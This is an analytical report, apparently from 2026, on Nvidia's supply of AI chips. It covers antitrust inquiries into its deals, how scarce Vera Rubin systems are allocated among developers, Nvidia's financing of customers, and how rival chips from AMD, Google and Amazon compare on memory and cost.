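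Finally, for Nvidia's purchases to harm competition, they must cause rivals to lose sales. The best public evidence of this is TrendForce's report that Google's growth suffered because it secured some critical components too late. The report shows that a rival lost out in the competition for supply, but Google might have avoided the problem by ordering earlier. Nvidia has not shut out its large competitors. AMD has signed deals worth billions of dollars with AI developers and cloud companies, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's packaging to rise in 2027.

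Smaller chip companies are more vulnerable than Google and Amazon, which can afford multi-year commitments and can use their chips in their own data centres. A start-up with no large customer can't safely promise to buy billions of dollars' worth of memory, and suppliers have less reason to believe such a promise. If Nvidia's commitments harm competition, they may mostly harm companies that never reach volume production, and this harm is difficult to measure.

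Customers are not necessarily worse off even when a rival loses a sale to Nvidia. If the amount of HBM is fixed, more for Nvidia means less for other buyers, but the world's total computing power may stay about the same. The greater danger is that rivals fail or stop investing, which would let Nvidia charge more. Nvidia's planned price increases are weak evidence of this, because its costs have risen and it expects lower margins even with the increases.

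A legal challenge would be difficult in the United States. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court held that the sawmill had to show that the bidding had led the competitor to sell its own products below cost, and that the competitor was likely to recover the losses later. Nvidia, with a gross margin near 75%, sells its chips far above cost. A court would apply a different test to contracts that lock up supply, considering how much of the market they close off and whether they have legitimate benefits.

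### Do the commitments create new supply?

Nvidia's best defence is that its contracts help suppliers expand, since a guaranteed buyer makes a new factory less risky. If the contracts lead to a new factory, rivals may eventually get more memory too.

The payment schedule only partly supports this. Nearly all the July commitments fall due by January 2029, too early to buy output from a memory plant whose construction starts now. The money will therefore mostly buy output from existing plants and those already under construction, though it could help suppliers equip the unfinished ones sooner. Nvidia says its commitments also cover manufacturing facilities, but it does not say how much new capacity they pay for.

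Large buyers in other markets have done the same. In 2005 Apple agreed to prepay five companies $1.25 billion for flash memory it needed for its iPods. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Such agreements are a normal way to deal with uncertain supply and are not in themselves a sign of wrongdoing. But they can affect competition more when the buyer already takes more than two-thirds of an input.

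### What the antitrust authorities are investigating

An authority that opens an investigation is only asking questions. It may later publish a finding that the company broke the law, and then impose a penalty. Neither Nvidia's August filing nor the autumn press reports mention an antitrust fine against Nvidia.

| Authority | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's sales practices, investments and acquisitions | Investigation |
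| United States | Groq licence and hirings | Investigation, with a formal request for information |
| United States | Purchase of Hugging Face | Questions about a deal not yet completed |
| China | Conditions of the Mellanox purchase | Preliminary finding against Nvidia |
| France | Nvidia's conduct | Investigation |
| European Union, United Kingdom, South Korea | Sales, allocation of supply, contracts and investments | Requests for information |

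The American investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the Justice Department is examining Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers. 鲍 adds that officials have asked whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

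This allegation depends on the shortage. A customer can refuse Nvidia's networking equipment and still buy as many chips as it wants when chips are plentiful, but when they are scarce, even an informal promise of a larger allocation could persuade it to drop another networking supplier. Nvidia could then use its strong position in AI chips to gain sales in other markets.

The department has also reviewed Nvidia's purchases of two software companies. Run:ai helps customers get more work out of their AI chips, and SchedMD makes open-source software that many supercomputers use to schedule jobs. The European Commission approved the Run:ai purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software openly available.

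In November the news site Semafor reported that three Justice Department proceedings, one of them about antitrust, could affect Nvidia (cited in Seyfferth, 2026, *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia*). Criminal prosecution did not seem likely for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026).

### Groq: a licence or a merger?

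In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, an American start-up that designs AI chips, and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Stan values the deal at $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts it at $17 billion. Groq still exists and may license the technology to others.

Groq's chips store a model's weights in memory on the logic die and need no HBM, so Groq was one of the few companies that could make AI chips without competing with Nvidia for HBM. Each die has very little memory, so a large model needs hundreds of dies, but the chips produce text very quickly. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq-based chips to supplement its own systems, and said in August that they were in full production.

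The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, which cites a *New York Times* story. Companies must notify the authorities of a large merger, which can then be blocked, but a licence and job offers normally don't need such approval.

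The department would have to show that the arrangement worked like a merger even though Nvidia did not buy Groq. The non-exclusive licence makes this harder, because Groq kept its technology. But Groq has lost its founder and other executives, and may no longer be able to compete as it did before. Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal. Nvidia says the deal promoted innovation and benefited consumers, but this doesn't explain why it chose a licence over a purchase.

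### Hugging Face: control over distribution

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. It hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million users, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced it would buy the company for $12.9 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

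The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use that control against rivals. Hugging Face does not make chips, but it influences how easily developers can run a model on different chips. An owner that also sells chips could give its own hardware better support or make new models available on that hardware first.

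Nvidia has a possible motive, since it warns in its July quarterly report that demand for its products could fall if developers run open models mainly on competitors' platforms. However, it has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud providers, as EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes. Nvidia has some reason to keep the promise, because developers could move their models elsewhere if they stopped trusting the site.

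By 29 October the department had not publicly issued a "second request", a demand for documents that extends the waiting period before a merger can close. It had not tried to block the purchase or change its terms.

### China, Europe and elsewhere

China's regulator has gone furthest in acting against Nvidia, though its case has little to do with scarce components. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. American export controls later forced Nvidia to offer weaker products in China. On 15 September 2025 the regulator published a preliminary finding that offering these weaker products discriminated against Chinese customers and broke the terms of the approval, but Nvidia could hardly have satisfied both governments. The regulator could fine Nvidia or restrict the company's networking business.

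France's competition authority is also investigating Nvidia, and is asking whether chips for games and chips for data centres are separate types of product. The answer can affect how dominant a company appears, since its share of a narrow market may be much larger than its share of a broad one.

Authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea, China and the United States have asked Nvidia how it allocates supply and what it has agreed with customers and suppliers. These requests come closest to the argument that Nvidia raises its rivals' costs, but no authority has yet publicly accused it of buying up memory or packaging to keep them from competitors.

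## Which AI developers get the newest Nvidia systems first?

Nvidia can't build enough systems for everyone who wants them. In November 2026, it raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). That was still well short of the doubling that customers' forecasts had implied in August. On 1 December, Kress, Nvidia's CFO, repeated the new forecast and said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026).

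Suppose Nvidia sells 100 units this year. Next year customers want 200, and it can supply 175. The shortage looks mild if all customers share it, but it is worse for the rest if Nvidia fills its favourite customers' orders in full.

| Share of demand that Nvidia serves in full | What the other customers get |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% of what they asked for |
| 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 37.5% |

The real gap is uncertain because customers may ask for more than they need, and part of the 75% will come from higher prices rather than additional systems.

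### How does Nvidia divide its systems?

Nvidia has not published a rule for who gets its newest systems first. In February 2024 Huang told investors that the company tried to allocate fairly and saw no point in sending chips to a data centre that wasn't ready. On the August 2026 call, Nvidia described itself as "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", since it does not run a competing cloud. Neither statement covers the case where two customers are ready and there is only enough supply for one.

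Ordering early and in volume should help. A large order that runs for years makes Nvidia's own commitments to its suppliers safer.

Good credit also helps buyers get new systems. According to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), customers generally pay shortly after delivery, but Nvidia has given some buyers with investment-grade ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. A large cloud company can therefore rent out its chips and earn money from them before it pays for them. Some other customers pay before delivery, and Nvidia received $15.6 billion in customer advances in the first half of fiscal 2027, about twice as much as a year earlier.

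A buyer also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. Huang said in August that customers often have to secure these two or three years ahead. In June 2024 CNBC reported that Elon Musk had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to his social media company X instead. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Even Microsoft has had this problem. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that it could end up with chips in stock that it could not plug in.

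Nvidia's own interests are harder to observe. In 2023 The Information reported that Nvidia was helping CoreWeave and other small cloud companies obtain scarce chips, partly because the biggest cloud companies were designing their own chips. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, then the head of the rival chipmaker Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a competitor.

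Some large customers believe that lobbying works. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Musk had spent a dinner begging Huang to take more of their money. Ellison told this as a funny story, and it does not show that the dinner changed anyone's allocation.

Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all received some of the new hardware early in 2026. Google and Amazon have developed their own chips for years, and an analyst on the August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing so too. The early deliveries don't fit a policy of punishing customers that develop their own chips. Refusing to serve these four would cost Nvidia some of its biggest sales and encourage them to switch sooner. Smaller customers have less bargaining power, so the deliveries don't settle whether Ross was right about them.

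Most developers also face a second round of allocation. Nvidia divides its systems among cloud companies, which decide how many to keep for their own models and which customers get the rest. A start-up may wait because Nvidia sent its cloud provider too few racks, or because the provider gave them to a larger customer.

### The first Vera Rubin deployments

Nvidia's announcements make it hard to tell when customers received Vera Rubin in quantity. Huang said in early June that it was in full production, and Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, repeated this in July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. But Nvidia told investors that production shipments began in August. Most systems that arrived before then were probably early units for testing.

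| Date in 2026 | Who received it | Developer served | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Selected customers | Not named | Samples |
| May | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Oracle | The three developers themselves; Oracle's customers | Vera processors only, without AI chips |
| June | CoreWeave, Oracle | Not named | First racks, for testing |
| July | Nvidia's own laboratory | OpenAI | Running OpenAI's workloads |
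| July | Google Cloud | Ineffable Intelligence | First system in use |
| July | Not named | Safe Superintelligence | Access announced |
| July | Nebius, in Finland | Not named | First rack |
| August | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | First Vera server and Rubin chip |
| July to September | OpenAI | OpenAI | Planned start of large-scale use |
| October | Oracle | Oracle's cloud customers | Racks available on its cloud |

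Nvidia sent customers the first Vera Rubin samples in the week of its February earnings call, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. The May deliveries were partly for publicity, and Buck carried the servers to the customers' offices himself (Nvidia, 2026). The servers contained Vera, the general-purpose processor that works alongside the Rubin chips, so developers could try some of their software on them but not train a large model.

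CoreWeave and Oracle were the first to get complete Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, according to Mujtaba (*The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72*). CoreWeave was also the first AI cloud to finish testing one, according to Chowdhry (*CoreWeave Completes Industry-First Bring-Up And Validation Of NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*). In July, OpenAI's workloads were running on a rack in a laboratory near Nvidia's headquarters (Roach, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, 2026). Oracle's cloud offered the racks by late October (ServerNews, *NVIDIA и Oracle расширят инфраструктуру OCI на базе Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026).

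Two start-ups on the list are more surprising. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, trains agents through trial and error in simulated environments instead of building language models. In a statement that Nvidia published, co-founder Lasse Espeholt credited both Nvidia and Google Cloud with giving the company early access. The other is Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported its access. Neither company would probably have got in so early if access depended only on order size, so Nvidia and the clouds evidently reserve some early systems for developers they find interesting or useful to be associated with.

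An early rack lets a developer adapt its software, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. Vera Rubin's first $20 billion of revenue, which Shilov reported, gives a rough idea of how many chips Nvidia sold at first. Nvidia says it earns about $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, so $20 billion would be about half a gigawatt. At Nvidia's ratio of 1.5 million chips to 4.25 gigawatts, that is roughly 180,000 chips, or about 2,500 racks. The number would be higher if customers bought less of Nvidia's networking and other equipment with each rack. All the buyers in the table and many others had to share these chips.

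### Was the Blackwell launch different?

Many of the same companies were among the first to get Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. In October 2024 Microsoft said it was the first cloud company running a Blackwell system, and OpenAI showed one of the first eight-chip servers. Dell shipped a complete rack to CoreWeave in November. CoreWeave opened its Blackwell racks to customers in February 2025, and that April it named Cohere, IBM and Mistral among the first to use them in large numbers. In 2026 Mistral is again among the early users, through an agreement with Microsoft that gives it thousands of Rubin chips.

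Blackwell brought in about $11 billion, or 31% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, in its first full quarter of sales, which ended in January 2025. Vera Rubin brought in nearly twice as much but made up only 19% of data-centre revenue, because that revenue had tripled in between. More customers than before were therefore still receiving the previous generation while the first buyers installed the new one.

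Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time that Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). The first Blackwell racks required new cooling and power equipment, which data centre operators now know how to handle. Because customers lose less time after delivery, their place in the queue accounts for more of their total delay.

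### Orders for millions of chips

On 26 August Nvidia announced that Amazon would deploy another 2 million Nvidia AI chips from that quarter through the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. That is an average of 250,000 per quarter for two years. Nvidia did not say how many would be Rubin chips, or how many Amazon would rent to other developers.

OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with large deployments through 2030. Nvidia said that a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million chips. At the same ratio, OpenAI's total would be:

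12 ÷ 4.25 × 1.5 million ≈ 4.2 million chips

This allows about 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the data centre's other equipment. Blackwell chips use less power than Rubin chips, so the total number of chips would be higher if Blackwell systems make up much of the 12 gigawatts, and lower if later generations need more power per chip.

Much of this capacity does not exist yet. OpenAI is leasing a campus that could reach 10 gigawatts (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Nvidia's guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of it in nine phases, the first of which Nvidia expects to open in fiscal 2029. OpenAI may also buy less, since the capacity is only "planned".

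Amazon's 2 million chips and OpenAI's 4.2 million may overlap, because OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement in November 2025 to rent Nvidia systems from Amazon. Even so, orders of this size take up a lot of future production. OpenAI's total alone is more than 20 times the number of Rubin chips Nvidia probably sold in the October quarter.

### How Nvidia finances its customers

Frontier developers want more computing power than they can finance alone. A landlord or bank may hesitate to rely on a young company to pay for a data centre for 20 years, even if its revenue is growing fast. Nvidia has therefore begun to use its own financial strength to back these companies.

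| Form of support | Size | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in frontier developers | nearly $50 billion | August 2026 |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus | up to $105 billion | August 2026 |
| Credit support for another frontier developer | for nearly 2 gigawatts | August 2026 |
| Agreements to rent capacity from neoclouds | $36 billion | July 2026 |
| Data centres leased to pass on to others | $20 billion | July 2026 |
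| Guarantees for neoclouds' leases | up to $3.5 billion | July 2026 |

These sums can't be added up as money spent, because Nvidia has already paid for the shares but pays under a guarantee only if the customer defaults.

Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is smaller than the two companies first planned. In September 2025 they signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centres. By early 2026 the plan had shrunk to a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). That would still be more than half of the nearly $50 billion that Nvidia has put into frontier developers.

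In Ohio, Nvidia promises to cover defined parts of OpenAI's rent and electricity if OpenAI fails to pay. Each guarantee starts with the lease for one phase and shrinks as OpenAI makes its payments over 20 years. It ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. In return, the site will host Nvidia systems almost exclusively. Nvidia also has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts there.

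Under its agreements with neoclouds, by contrast, Nvidia promises to rent part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does. Without that promise, a lender usually wants the neocloud to sign up one large tenant for many years before it will finance the site, which leaves little capacity for anyone else. Suppose a neocloud builds a site with 10,000 chips and Nvidia promises to rent 4,000 of them if needed. The lender can count on that income while the neocloud looks for customers who will pay more. If the neocloud rents out all 10,000 chips, Nvidia owes nothing and may receive a share of the revenue above the guaranteed minimum.

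Nvidia also wants other investors to provide much more of the money. In August it signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion for AI data centres. Nvidia warns in its quarterly report that these may not lead to final contracts.

This support helps a developer meet two of Nvidia's practical conditions, credit and a powered site. It is less clear whether an investment also gets the developer its systems sooner. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Mistral, CoreWeave and Nebius, all of which received Vera Rubin hardware or firm promises of it early. But it tends to invest in companies that would be important customers anyway. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta were also early customers for Vera Rubin, and they didn't need Nvidia's money.

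### Is this circular financing?

Critics argue that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. It invests in a developer, the developer rents computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company uses the rent to buy Nvidia systems. Tech Times calls this circular financing the "real legacy" of the deal.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on Nvidia systems. At a gross margin of 75%, those systems cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make, so it has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $2.5 billion. Nvidia also reports $10 billion in revenue, which looks as if it came from an independent customer.

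During a shortage, though, Nvidia could probably have sold the same systems to another buyer for about the same amount, so financing this developer does not add $10 billion to its sales. While the shortage lasts, its investments mainly change who gets the systems.

But the shortage depends partly on customers that Nvidia supports. In August Kress said that frontier developers that Nvidia expects to support with its balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. In the earlier example, a quarter of the 175 units supplied is about 44 units. Without those orders, demand would fall from 200 units to 156, which is below supply. In practice these developers could still pay for some systems without Nvidia's help, and other customers might order more, so the shortage would probably shrink rather than disappear.

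*Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a revenue forecast of $130 billion for the January quarter, which would bring fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion. If revenue then grew 75%, it would reach $741 billion in fiscal 2028, and a quarter of Nvidia's business would be worth about $185 billion.

Nvidia acknowledged on the August call that some people would call its support circular, but said, "We see it differently." It argued that the developers have real customers and fast-growing revenue, and that most of its systems go to companies that have investment-grade credit or are backed by a company that does. Independent lenders also assess each neocloud project. Nvidia said other customers could use the systems if a developer failed.

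That last argument is convincing if one developer fails while everyone else is short of chips, but much weaker if demand for AI falls across the industry. Nvidia would then have to pay under its guarantees just as its sales fell, its shares in developers lost value and few other tenants wanted the data centres.

### How concentrated are Nvidia's customers?

Hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion, or 55%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter. The remaining $40.3 billion came from neoclouds, companies in other industries, governments and others. Nvidia expects the two groups to bring in about equal revenue in future. During the July quarter, it moved one company into the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed.

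Nvidia's revenue appeared to become much less concentrated among a few customers in the July quarter. Only one direct customer was large enough to be listed separately, with 16% of revenue, compared with three in the April quarter that together made up 54%. But direct customers are often system builders, so the change may be weak evidence of who uses the chips.

| Location of direct customer's headquarters | April quarter | July quarter |
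|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

Many of Nvidia's system builders are Taiwanese. If Nvidia's largest customer were an American cloud company that began buying its racks through one of these builders instead of directly from Nvidia, it would appear to buy less even though the racks went to the same data centres. The figures are consistent with such a shift, but the Taiwanese builders could also have been supplying new customers.

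At the end of July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, and five direct customers owed 70% of it. These unpaid bills were more concentrated than Nvidia's sales, partly because some large customers have longer to pay.

### What is left for start-ups, universities and smaller countries?

A start-up rarely needs to buy a rack, but it needs a cloud company willing to rent it part of one. Nvidia said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". It expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Start-ups will not get all the new capacity, because hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds when their own data centres are full.

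Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds could help smaller tenants, but they are small compared with the biggest orders. The $36 billion averages $6 billion a year over six years. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, that would pay for about 170,000 chips running continuously, less than a tenth of Amazon's order. The payments do not begin until fiscal 2028.

Rental prices began to rise before Vera Rubin arrived. Amazon cut the price of its H100 machines by 44% in June 2025, but in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving an eight-chip H200 machine by 15% in most regions, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour (almost $5 per chip). The H200 was more than a year old by then, and customers normally expect to pay less as a chip ages.

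Waiting times vary widely with the product cycle. The investment bank UBS estimated in early 2024 that the wait for an H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. That October, Morgan Stanley reported that Nvidia had sold all the Blackwell chips it could make for the next 12 months. Nvidia does not publish a waiting time for Vera Rubin, but said in August that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its fiscal year in January 2028. New customers without a large order or a prepared site can expect to be among the last served.

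University researchers usually work with far fewer chips. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 GPUs for all its work. Renting 68 H200s for 30 days at Amazon's January 2026 price would cost about $240,000. A laboratory might afford this once for an important experiment, but researchers usually need many attempts before one succeeds.

Public programmes fill part of the gap. The American government's National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, gives researchers free computing time on public and donated commercial machines, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in support. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about as many as Amazon will receive every two days at its average rate of 250,000 a quarter.

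Public machines also tend to be a generation behind when they open, because governments take a long time to approve and build them. Britain announced Isambard-AI in 2023 and opened the full machine in July 2025 with Hopper-generation chips, several months after CoreWeave began renting out racks of the newer Blackwell chips. A government can avoid this by ordering chips that do not exist yet. In May 2025 the United States announced Doudna, a Vera Rubin supercomputer for a national laboratory in California, planned for delivery in late 2026. Thousands of scientists from many fields will share it, so few AI researchers will get large parts of it for long.

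University of Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had a large AI data centre. But Nvidia's sales for national AI projects more than tripled in the year to July 2026. Most of these sales go through regional cloud companies, such as Firebird in Armenia, Yotta in India and Cassava Technologies in Africa. Nvidia argues that governments will give land and electricity more readily to a local company than to a foreign hyperscaler, which would solve one of the problems that delay buyers.

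India also subsidises AI chip rental. By late 2025 its national AI programme had arranged access to about 38,000 chips at an average of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. A start-up in Bangalore could then rent some kinds of chip for much less than an American start-up could, but the whole programme had fewer chips than Amazon expects to receive from Nvidia in two weeks.

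## Can developers keep pace by using chips that Nvidia does not design?

Developers that can't get enough Nvidia systems can buy AI chips from AMD, or rent chips that Google and Amazon first designed for their own use. Some of these chips now produce text more cheaply than Nvidia's Blackwell systems, and Anthropic relies on them for much of its work. Switching may get a developer chips sooner, but almost all of these chips depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia's, with memory coming from three makers and wafers and packaging from TSMC.

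### The newest chips compared

Companies often announce AI chips a year or more before customers can use them. The first table covers chips already in use, with bandwidth in terabytes per second.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Logic process | First volume use | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 22 | 3 nm | August 2026 | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, OpenAI |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB HBM4 | 19.6 | 2 nm and 3 nm | Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle |
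| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 192 GB HBM3E | 7.4 | 3 nm | November 2025 | Google, Anthropic |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB HBM3E | 4.9 | 3 nm | December 2025 | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud customers |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB HBM3E | 7 | 3 nm | January 2026 | Microsoft, partly to run OpenAI's models |
| Meta MTIA 2i | 128 GB LPDDR5 | 0.2 | 5 nm | 2024 | Meta, for advertising and recommendations |

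Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, slightly more than the figure from Ali and colleagues. AMD sells the MI455X in Helios, a 72-chip rack that competes with Nvidia's racks. *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026) reports that the first Helios racks are running at the five companies in the table, but *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems.

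All the chips in the table except Meta's MTIA 2i combine HBM with TSMC's CoWoS packaging. The MTIA 2i needs neither because it uses LPDDR5, a type of memory common in phones. It can read only about 205 GB per second, so it would make about two passes per second through a model with 100 GB of active weights. That bandwidth is enough for Meta's recommendation models but far too low for a large language model. Meta's newer MTIA chips, which it designed for generative AI, use HBM.

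The next table covers chips that companies have announced but not yet made generally available.

| Chip | Purpose | Memory | Bandwidth | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | Training | 216 GB HBM3E | 6.5 | "Coming soon" in November 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i | Running models | 288 GB HBM3E | 8.6 | "Coming soon" in November 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i Max | Agents with long texts | Two TPU 8i chips in one package | about 17.2 | "Coming soon" in November 2026 |
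| Amazon Trainium4 | Training and running models | about 288 GB | about 24.5 | Second half of 2027 |

The Google figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. In April Google expected the first two chips to be ready later in 2026, according to heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, but the research firm NAND Research gives a date of late 2027. The Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's specifications multiplied by the gains that Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, gave in December: twice the memory, five times the bandwidth and ten times the arithmetic speed (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). A year earlier Amazon had aimed for only six times the arithmetic speed and four times the bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

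OpenAI is also designing its own chips. In October 2025 it and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of them, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI publicly compared one of its chips, Jalapeño, favourably with Blackwell, but this is the designer's own assessment, as are Amazon's claims for Trainium4.

### A custom chip avoids Nvidia's margin but not the shortage

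At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, a chip with $12,500 of production costs sells for $50,000. AMD's company-wide margin is about 55%, which would put the price of the same chip at around $27,800. Google and Amazon pay for their own design work and for partners such as Broadcom, but they can still pay much less than Nvidia's price.

Tests have found these savings. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures how cheaply different chips produce text. In September, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported the benchmark's first results for Google's Ironwood, which delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen 3.5, an open Chinese model. In November, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that both Ironwood and Trainium3 matched or beat Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, on cost per token.

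Trainium3's advantage depends on what a customer needs. In a test that imitated AI agents at work, it led Nvidia's GB300 by 4% and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, but the GB300 began answering sooner (EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026)). The benchmark uses the owner's costs, whereas a developer that rents Trainium3 also pays Amazon's profit, so Amazon may keep part of the saving. These comparisons are with Blackwell, and Nvidia's early customers are already moving to Vera Rubin.

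Lower prices do not necessarily get a developer more chips. Suppose a developer has $10 billion, enough for 200,000 chips at $50,000 each or about 360,000 at $27,800. If the cheaper chip's designer has secured memory for only 150,000, the developer gets 150,000 and has almost $6 billion left over. It cannot spend that money on more of the cheaper chips, because the memory makers have already sold the HBM those chips would need.

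### When do other chips add to supply?

An individual developer can gain from using another company's chips. Amazon and Google have their own allocations of wafers and packaging, so a developer can rent their chips without waiting for Nvidia to deliver. But a stack of HBM used in a TPU can't also be used in a Rubin chip, so Nvidia's rivals increase the world's total computing power only if they use parts that would otherwise sit idle or get more computing power from the scarce ones.

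Using older memory helps a little. Google chose HBM3E instead of HBM4 for its new TPUs, apparently to reduce costs and improve yield. Memory makers don't need a foundry for HBM3E's base die, and if Micron's forecast was right, HBM3E also takes less wafer capacity per gigabyte than HBM4. But both generations use DRAM wafers, so a memory maker that expands one has less capacity for the other.

Google's TPU 8t has less total memory bandwidth than Ironwood, probably because it has fewer memory stacks. It has six, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), while Ironwood has eight. Tom's Hardware takes the 11.5% lower total to mean that the TPU 8t's memory runs more slowly, but each of its stacks delivers about 1.09 terabytes per second, compared with 0.92 on Ironwood. Google seems to have saved on the number of stacks and kept their speed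 high.

The TPU 8i Max avoids HBM4 in a different way, by putting two chips' worth of HBM3E in one package. This roughly doubles the bandwidth, but presumably takes 16 stacks instead of 8, so it doesn't relieve the memory shortage.

On paper, Nvidia gets more performance from each gigabyte of memory than Google or AMD does. The next table divides each chip's bandwidth and peak speed by its memory capacity.

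| Chip | Bandwidth per GB of memory | Peak 4-bit operations per second per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 76 GB per second | 174 trillion |
| MI455X | 45 GB per second | 93 trillion |
| TPU 8t | 30 GB per second | 58 trillion |
| TPU 8i | 30 GB per second | 35 trillion |

By this measure, moving memory from Nvidia to its rivals could reduce the world's total computing power. The comparison is rough, because real programs rarely reach peak speed and a gigabyte of HBM4 takes more wafer capacity than a gigabyte of HBM3E. Still, a custom chip that is cheap to build does not necessarily use memory efficiently.

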